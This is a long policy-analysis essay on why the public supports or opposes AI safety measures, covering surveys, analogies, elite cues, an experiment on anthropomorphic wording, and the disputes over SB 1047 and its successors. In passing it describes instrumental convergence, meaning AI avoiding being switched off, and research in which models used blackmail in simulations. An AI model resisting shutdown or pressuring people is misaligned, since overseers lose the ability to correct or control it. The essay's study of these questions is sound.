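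Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. It is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. As in the seven-country survey, worry may have led people to learn about these ideas, rather than the reverse. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

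Two people who both believe AI is easy to switch off can still disagree about a shutdown requirement. One may think the law is pointless because every computer has a plug, while the other supports it because it would cost nothing. A pollster who knew someone's mental model could guess what they think the measure would do, but would find it harder to guess whether they would support it.

Many people picture AI as something people make and use, rather than as ordinary software or a rebel. Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of Its Creators*, found this view among both the 25 members of the American public and the 20 AI experts they interviewed. Someone who thinks this way may look first at the company's conduct and, without being mistaken about anything, prefer penalties for careless firms to rules about what a model can do.

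### The harm people have in mind

A measure can look useful or useless depending on the harm a person wants it to prevent. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57% of American adults rated the risks of AI to society as high. When Pew asked this group for their main reason, the most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Only 17% of the group, or about a tenth of all adults, were concerned about people's ability to control AI. Some of them may not have been thinking of AI escaping human control, since one man Pew quotes under this heading worried that society would be too slow to regulate.

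The federal bills on frontier models mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A teacher who fears that AI will stop children thinking for themselves might support "AI safety testing" because she thinks it would help. She would be mistaken about the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, which does not address that fear. If she then rejected the bill for ignoring her concern, her answer to a poll would change from support to opposition once she understood the bill.

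People also differ in how much weight they give to risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), since published in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and rated each one's likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad it was overall.

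The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them. The two groups had similar views on some subjects, including AI that makes medical diagnoses and the criminal use of AI, but differed on AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. In their overall judgements, the experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did.

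The difference in weighting makes it hard to defend treating the experts' ratings as correct and the public's as ignorance. Two people can agree on what an audit requires and on its chance of catching a fault, and still disagree about whether it is worth a delay, because one of them minds the risk more. No fact about the audit would remove that disagreement. Brauner and colleagues cite a similar comparison on nanotechnology, in which the gap between experts and laypeople reflected values as well as knowledge. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. Academic AI experts may also have been more hopeful about AI from the start, since they chose to work on it. Both groups rated scenarios describing what AI might do, not rules for it, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of how either group would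 judge an audit or a pause.

### Comparisons with medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

People can also reason from an industry they know, assuming that an AI regulator would do what that industry's regulator does. Pollsters sometimes invite this comparison, as Monmouth and Rethink Priorities did when they asked about a federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines.

In the United States, a company must test a new drug on people in several stages and then persuade the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective before selling it. Testing AI models before release is similar in that the producer must supply evidence before the public is exposed to the product, and somebody else examines that evidence. But the comparison is misleading about permission, and could lead someone to mistake Anthropic's draft bill for a licensing scheme. It also suggests the wrong timescale,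 because drug trials usually take years, while the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the NSA two months at most.

AI models differ from drugs in deeper ways. A drug trial measures whether one fixed substance treats a particular condition. A frontier model has many uses, its developer may change it every few weeks, and there is no agreed set of tests for its safety. The people who take a drug suffer most of its side effects, whereas a cyberattack carried out with a model harms people who never used it. A model could also cause damage on its developer's own computers before release, so a rule that copied drug approval too closely would come too late to prevent that.

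Aviation is a better comparison for incident reporting. Regulators certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and in the United States a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes the causes. Flying has become very safe partly because the industry learns from its accidents. But it could learn this way because each accident was limited to one or two aircraft and the people beneath them. Many supporters of a pause fear that the first serious AI accident could be too large to learn from. Someone who reasons from aviation will expect the rules to improve after each failure, and may not see why anyone would want to stop before one happens. That person might also understand the pause but think a disaster on that scale unlikely.

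Aviation can provide an argument for outside audits of AI. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Someone who remembers this may be less willing to let AI developers test their own models.

People who worry about frontier AI describe risks like those of nuclear power, where disasters are rare but can harm people far away. Governments license nuclear plants and control the supply of nuclear material, and some proposals would similarly control AI chips. But companies make enormous numbers of chips, most of which have harmless uses. Reactors also stay where they are built, while anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can run it elsewhere.

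The comparison with a nuclear reactor is especially tricky for a shutdown requirement. Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, which makes an off switch sound like a complete solution. At Fukushima in 2011, the working reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down because the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Someone who knows this might ask what else has to keep working after a developer switches off a model, such as the hospitals or banks that relied on it.

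Nuclear power can also persuade people to oppose AI regulation. A person who thinks that licensing made reactors too expensive to build may expect it to do the same to AI. Right or wrong, that is a forecast and not a misreading. (Nuclear weapons are a different comparison again, and suggest treaties and bans more than licences.)

### Elite cues and trust

An elite cue is a signal from a trusted party, expert or organisation that people use in place of studying a proposal. For example, someone who can't judge the computing threshold in a bill hears that a senator they like opposes it. They assume the senator shares their values and has looked into the bill, so they oppose it too. If both assumptions are true, this can be a sensible way to decide.

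Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) describes a case where judging measures by who supported them worked well. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing and very complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much as well-informed people did. They could not have described the proposals, yet studying them would probably not have changed their votes. So when an opponent of an AI bill cannot say what it requires, that alone doesn't show that misunderstanding caused the opposition.

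Cues can also override a policy's content. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a generous or a strict welfare programme and told some of them which party supported it. Without the cue, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. With it, students tended to follow their party even when it backed the programme they would otherwise have disliked, and they denied that the party had influenced them. But in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that when people were given a fuller description of a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as party leaders' positions did. Together, these experiments suggest that cues should matter most for measures that voters know only by name, which now include most AI safety measures.

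The evidence on AI itself is thinner. The SB 1047 poll that named the bill's backers and critics gives only a hint. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's politics, and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. This fits the idea that parties guide opinion, but left-wing and right-wing voters may also want different things from regulation without taking cues from politicians. Cremaschi and colleagues also assumed in their statistical model that politics could affect views of AI but not the reverse, so their results do not establish the direction of influence.

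A cue works only if people trust its source, and EMARKETER reports that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that the country's companies would build and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of experts, which makes the public's distrust hard to attribute to ignorance. This distrust can raise or lower support for a measure. It is a good reason to want outside audits, but also a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's draft bill, because Anthropic wrote it. People who assume that Anthropic exempted itself are mistaken, though they may be right to suspect that the bill would hurt its smaller rivals.

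Someone who distrusts government might accept a private auditor but oppose letting the NSA inspect the same model for the same dangers. If a survey question about "safety testing" doesn't mention who would do it, each respondent has to imagine a tester.

People trust experts more, but experts disagree. Brauner and colleagues cite research arguing that experts' public statements can raise concern about some AI risks, including human extinction, more than any actual incident has. In Field's survey, 43% of experts thought such risks were overstated, though 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. People can therefore easily find expert support for either view.

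### Stories and the words people use for AI

A measure seems sensible to people if it would have interrupted the events of a story they know. In the familiar film plot, a machine disobeys its makers, so the obvious remedy is an off switch. If a terrorist gets a recipe for a virus from a chatbot, the remedy is to test the chatbot before release. A story about a founder who can't keep up with the paperwork at her tiny company makes any rule look harmful, even one that wouldn't apply to her.

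Stories about AI are mixed. Brauner and colleagues describe one study that found four hopeful and four fearful narratives about AI in Britain, and another that found *New York Times* coverage of AI over three decades was more positive than negative. A third study found that newspaper headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT, often presenting AI as beyond human control.

Critics also worry about anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms. Saying that a model "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates" could lead readers to imagine a mind where there is none, and this might affect their views of safety measures. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change people's views of AI and found little sign that they do.

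The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science or AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 and kept 815. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned briefing packet and then answered more questions. Each packet was seven or eight pages long and contained excerpts from three published articles. A short reading test followed each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right.

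Hou and colleagues edited neutral articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on services such as Netflix. They made two versions of each article, one anthropomorphic and one plain. In the anthropomorphic version, they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which they changed to "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. For the plain version, they also replaced other verbs that suggest human abilities, or rewrote sentences so that people used the system instead of the system acting alone.

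A fifth group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers added to check that reading could change anyone's views within a single session. It contained unedited excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's research on models that used blackmail in simulations.

The questions, which yielded 13 measures, covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues compared the average change among readers of the anthropomorphic packets with that among readers of the plain ones. They reported the results as Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They counted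 a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The other, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For safety testing, the data were about eight times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one, and for loss of control about seven times. This is stronger evidence against an effect than a failure to find one. When the researchers analysed the two subjects separately, seven measures favoured no effect for language models and ten for recommendation systems, and the rest were inconclusive. They found no evidence that the wording mattered more for one subject than for the other, though most of those comparisons were inconclusive.

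The Doomsday packet changed some of its readers' views. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32, with strong evidence for both changes. The evidence favoured no change on three measures, including the developer's responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other eight. Surprisingly, those eight included loss of control, the main subject of much of the packet.

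The questions may explain that last result. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about responsibility, loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading. On loss of control, people first considered fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they considered whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral articles, but by only 0.14 in the Doomsday group. The Doomsday packet may therefore have increased fear of losing control, with the stronger statements hiding the increase. The fall in confidence in testing looks more reliable, because confidence rose slightly in all four other groups, which answered the same two sets of questions.

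Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and the researchers counted the anthropomorphic phrases they used. The paper claims strong evidence that the Doomsday packet increased the number of these phrases, but the reported Bayes factor of 2.671 is inconclusive by the paper's own standard. There was weak evidence of no difference between the anthropomorphic and plain packets.

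These results come from one session of careful reading. The participants were younger than the general population and leaned Democratic. The exclusions removed 38 of the 200 people who had read the plain packet on language models but only three of the 100 in the Doomsday group. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of headlines about machines that "think" could have an effect that a 40-minute session cannot reveal. Still, a text's claims about AI seem to matter more than its verbs. Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves may have alarmed people by claiming that AI has this ability, not just by using a human word.

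The result on safety testing matters most for AI safety measures. People who read about the dangers of AI became less confident that testing could deal with those dangers. The experiment didn't measure support, so it is unclear whether such readers would give up on testing, want more of it or favor a pause. An advocate who describes catastrophes to win support for audits could persuade some people that audits don't work. Finding out whether warnings and other messages change support would require experiments on the messages themselves.

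### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand a subject, however they formed their view of it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices worked. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding lower.

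In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked Americans about policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People who tried to explain exactly how a policy would work then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Those who only listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. In a final experiment, people who had explained a policy were less likely to donate a small bonus payment to a group that campaigned on the issue.

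This finding appealed to people worried about polarisation because it suggested that a person could become less extreme without learning anything new. Applied to AI, it would mean asking supporters and opponents of a pause to explain which work would stop, how stopping it would reduce the danger and what would end the pause. Many would find that they couldn't, and would supposedly soften their views.

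The more useful half of the finding did not replicate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments with larger samples and published the results in 2021 as *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. After trying to explain a policy, people again reported understanding it less well, but their positions became no more moderate, and the effect on donations did not reappear.

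The evidence therefore still shows that people overestimate their understanding, and that asking them to explain a measure can lower their confidence. This is useful to researchers because a person's explanation may reveal what they take the measure to mean, and interviewers have developed this into a method for mapping mental models. But there is little reason to expect the exercise to reduce either opposition to an AI bill or support for one. Someone who opposes the Gottheimer–Lawler bill because they distrust the NSA will still distrust the agency after finding that they can't explain how it would test a model. A person can also admit to knowing less about the bill than they thought without understanding it any better, and may still believe that it covers every small company in the country.

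## How have misreadings of bills fed opposition and changed the bills?

Bold Decision told voters that California's SB 1047 would fine small startups, repeating one of several disputed claims about the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Legislators rewrote it several times before passing it, partly because of objections that misdescribed it. The earlier versions are public, so readers can compare each critic's claim with the text available at the time.

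Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, describes four disputed claims: that developers had to prove their models safe, that they could be jailed for honest mistakes, that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, and that the bill covered startups. Brookings is right about most of this, but some of the claims were fair when critics first made them, and Brookings misdescribes one early version of the bill.

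### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in the main threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

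Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. One of the bill's examples was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The others were mass casualties or $500 million in damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

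The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, this meant about $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could seek these penalties only if critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, but this condition didn't apply to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something. Brookings gets this slightly wrong by applying the condition to all lawsuits by the attorney general. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) points out that no developer needed a government agency's permission before training.

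Earlier versions differed on all four of the disputed points:

| | April 8, 2024 | June 5, 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | The same, plus costly fine-tuning of a covered model |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous ability, to qualify for lighter duties | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
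| Perjury | Applied to the certificate claiming lighter duties | Applied to that certificate and to the annual one | Removed |
| Shutdown | Copies on computers held by "a person" | Copies on computers held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under some licences | Models and copies that the developer controls |

### Certainty about safety

Many critics claimed that the bill would require developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. In a letter, a group of researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible", and Brookings agrees that it would have been. But when the researchers published their letter, the bill required only "reasonable assurance". Legislators had added a sentence on June 5 to explain that this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

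Critics of the spring version had a better case. In the California Legislature's text of April 8, a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination". This required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous ability or came close to having one, even after outside experts had modified it to bring that ability out. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called this effectively impossible in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), because the developer had to decide before training, when nobody could know what the model would be able to do. The group was probably right, but it went too far when it added that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", because the bill listed only catastrophic ones.

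The determination was also optional. Developers who could not make it could still train the model if they followed the safety plan and the other duties and no unreasonable risk remained. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless told legislators in June that the clause, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption", prevented companies "from training frontier models altogether". The Assembly committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet, and deleted the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because the exemption existed only to excuse some developers from other duties. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that people had "willfully misrepresented" such a clause, though it is hard to know whether this was deliberate.

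Another page from the same industry group, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, makes a modest duty look impossible by quoting only part of the bill. According to the group, anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it "does not have a hazardous capability". Those words come from an exemption in the California Legislature's text of June 5. The page omits that the requirement applied only to developers who wanted the exemption, and that they had only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked such a capability.

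"Reasonable assurance" was still the standard in July, when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the bill. On August 15, Wiener changed it to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, which is based on what a sensible person would have done in the same position. According to Brookings, the misrepresentation "likely played a role" in the change, which probably made the standard less rigorous but more legally predictable. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a different reason in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explaining that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm. Critics had reasonably made the same point, so both a false claim and a fair one may have contributed to the change.

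### Jail for perjury

The June text required a senior executive to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings quotes an even more extreme claim, that the bill punished "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

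Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true. Wiener replied to Y Combinator, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The June text also protected a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

Wiener denied that the bill threatened prison, but the Chamber of Progress objected that perjury carries up to four years. The group was right that an executive who knowingly lied on the certificate could have gone to prison. But it also claimed that a developer could be charged with perjury for failing to imagine every harmful use of a model, the same mistake Y Combinator had made.

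Dean Ball, who later helped write the September poll on the bill, made a more careful argument in a newspaper column. He imagined a hacker who asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. He warned that the chatbot's developer might be investigated for perjury, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because somebody used a Mustang in a bank robbery. An investigation can be ruinous even if it ends without a charge, and Brookings acknowledges that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor. But the comparison with Ford overlooks that the developer would have been answering for its own sworn statement, not for the hacker's crime.

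Wiener removed the penalty of perjury on August 15. Executives would instead have signed "statements of compliance", and the existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would have applied. This amendment is the easiest to trace to a misreading, because the only other reason Calvin's summary gives for it is to conform with existing law. Brookings suspects the change would have made little practical difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer.

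### The shutdown requirement and open models

The developer of an open model cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If SB 1047 had required developers to be able to do this, nobody could lawfully have released an open model above the bill's threshold. Whether the bill required it depends on the version.

Under the April text, a developer had to be able to stop a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the possession of "a person". Taken literally, "a person" could mean anyone, including a stranger who had downloaded the model. People who worried about open models that spring had therefore read the bill correctly, or at least reasonably. The April text contradicts Brookings, which writes that versions before June 20 had "unambiguously required developer control".

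The June 5 version covered only computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor negotiated separately. This exemption was presumably meant to protect open models, which come with a standard licence that anyone can accept, but a reader could easily miss that. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

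The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition. From June 20, a full shutdown meant stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a downloaded copy seemed to be exempt, but the words "a covered model" were not limited to models the developer controlled. In the analysis that proposed this wording, the committee assured the public that the duty applied only to models that developers "themselves control", and that the open-source community could "rest easy". The committee wanted the clause to work this way, but the wording did not justify so much confidence that it would.

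In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill "shackles" open-source development by requiring a "kill switch", as CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's newsletter, reported. Brookings treats this claim as ambiguous, which seems right, though the more likely reading of the bill was against her. The bill limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, which would have been pointless if "a covered model" had included every copy in the world. Still, a company about to spend $100 million on an open model might not want to rely on that reading.

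The final text applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the model as well as its copies, which settled the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) accordingly described a duty to turn off models that companies "directly control". A smaller remaining duty could still have affected users of open models. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Someone running an open model on that scale could have lost access to the hardware, but the model itself would not have contained a switch.

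### Coverage of startups

In April, the bill had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. It was fair to worry about startups at that point, because cheaper computing and better training methods might have let a small company build such a model within a few years. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also noted that earlier amendments had left the words "in 2024" in the definition by mistake.

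The June 5 amendments removed the performance test and added the $100 million floor. After that, the bill did not directly regulate small startups, but critics kept claiming that it did. Li wrote in August that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. Most startups adapt a model that a large company has already paid to train, but the Chamber of Progress argued that startups build frontier models while large companies favour derivative ones.

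The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings attributes this to a misunderstanding of how the bill defined a developer, but the firm was literally right about costs. When the Assembly committee rewrote the bill in June, it kept the minimum training cost for new models but gave fine-tuned ones only a computing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The claim was still misleading if listeners concluded that the bill covered everyday fine-tuning, because an ordinary startup would not have come near that threshold. From 2027, however, a new state body could have reset the threshold, and the bill set no minimum cost that would have kept inexpensive fine-tuning exempt if it were lowered.

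The August amendments closed the gap by setting a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. Even so, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice, warned that an agency could revise the definition of a covered model. An agency could revise the computing thresholds, but the bill fixed both dollar floors apart from inflation adjustments, so the letter's argument about regulatory whim is weaker than it sounds. NetChoice had a better objection to how the bill measured cost. Large customers negotiate private discounts with cloud companies, so it is hard to know the "average market price" of computing. The bill reduced this problem by letting developers make a reasonable estimate, but a company close to the threshold might still have been unsure whether it was covered.

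### Objections that needed no misreading

In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats argued that the standards and tests the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological and similar weapons. They also doubted that one state could restrict open models, since Californians would still have access to models released elsewhere. The bill would have been harder to avoid than that suggests because, according to The American Prospect, it would have applied to anyone doing business in California. A foreign or anonymous developer might still have ignored it.

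Indirect effects on open models were another serious concern. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* granted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that the threat of liability would gradually end the release of open models. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* added that smaller companies often build on these models and would suffer if larger companies stopped sharing them. This argument about startups is much better than the claim that the bill regulated them.

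Brookings concedes that a jury might decide releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care, because people have removed the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it argues that negligence law might already lead to the same result without SB 1047. The disagreement is therefore about how courts would have applied the bill and how companies would have reacted, which can't be determined from the bill's text.

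R Street and its allies also disliked the cost threshold. A company that spent more than $100 million on a model would be regulated, but a rival that built an equally capable one for less six months later might not be. This objection rested on an accurate reading of the bill, and the problem got worse as legislators tried to reassure small companies.

Misreadings don't explain every change to SB 1047, because a well-informed objection from Anthropic had at least as much effect. The company asked legislators to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred or become imminent. Brookings considers the resulting amendment the most significant because it greatly weakened the bill. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* also credits Anthropic with many of the final amendments. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as The American Prospect reported.

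The misreadings also failed to persuade most legislators. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16, according to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation. Opposition had grown, but we can't tell from these votes how much of it came from false claims, sound objections or lobbying.

### What Newsom objected to

The governor's veto is better evidence of whether misreadings defeated the bill, because he had to explain it. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he did not mention the subjects of the four claims (jail, proof of safety, the shutdown requirement and open models). He criticised the bill for covering too few developers.

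His main objection was that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He had read the bill correctly. The state could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million cost floor, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. The Assembly committee had noticed the same weakness in June and accepted that legislators might have to revisit it.

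Supporters had relied on that floor to reassure startups. It made the false claim about small companies easy to refute, but it also made the bill easier to attack as too narrow. This suggests that narrowing a bill to correct a misreading can lose support as well as win it. The startup campaign did not necessarily cause the veto, though, since the bill had always focused on very large models.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where and how people use a model. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This is a little unfair, because the duties concerned catastrophic harms and did not regulate basic functions one by one. But a developer would have had the same duties whether customers used its model to run a power grid or to write birthday cards. Wiener wanted to regulate the model because a dangerous ability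 can spread to many uses, while Newsom wanted rules that took more account of those uses.

Unlike many of the bill's opponents, Newsom thought that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that evidence supported it. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto message is the best direct evidence about why he vetoed SB 1047, and nothing in it suggests that he misunderstood the bill. But a governor may leave some of his reasons out of a public message. Newsom was also under pressure from technology investors and senior members of his own party, some of whom may have believed false claims about the bill, so the message can't rule out that those claims influenced his decision indirectly.

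### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener also wrote this bill, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The law kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its whistleblower protections, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the state can fine them for violations.

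SB 53 dropped much of what people had fought over. It has no shutdown requirement, no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no mandatory outside audit. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but expressly exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption addresses the fear behind the perjury dispute, and people can understand it without knowing the legal meaning of perjury.

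The new law, SB 53, also treats small companies differently. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so nobody has to estimate the market price of cloud computing. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish some basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, so the law does not exempt every startup.

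New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, the bill would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended law relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports instead of the ban. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which SB 1047 had also proposed, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Illinois legislators took up frontier AI in SB 315.

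SB 53 is easier to describe than SB 1047, but it also requires much less of companies, so its passage does not show that clearer drafting made the difference. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on frontier AI, and Wiener drew on their report when he revised SB 53. The new bill left out the most contested duties, so many of SB 1047's opponents had less to oppose, whether or not they had understood the earlier bill.

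### Location checks on AI chips

A dispute in Washington over AI chips shows a similar confusion between two powers. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers can buy them in another country and move them to China. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips above a certain performance level. Exporters would have to tell the Department of Commerce if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

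One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometres away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The main weakness is that anyone who managed to copy the key could reply from somewhere else.

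This procedure doesn't stop the chip from working. If a chip gives the wrong answer, or none, officials can investigate the buyer or refuse to license further sales. To disable the chip, its maker would have to build in something else, such as firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) that won't run without a valid licence.

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, replied to such proposals in August 2025 with a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* In it, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that a hidden way into a chip would help hackers and hostile governments, because no one can guarantee that only the right people will use it. He cited the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the American government promoted in 1993. It gave officials a way to decrypt the calls, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

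Cotton's bill did not propose the "kill switches" that Nvidia objected to, but Nvidia did not invent the idea. In May of that year, Representative Bill Foster, who later co-sponsored the House version, had told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill required only the tracking, though it also told the Department of Commerce to study whether further security mechanisms should follow. People who had heard Foster could easily have believed that the bill included a kill switch, and even those who read the bill could have feared that one would come later.

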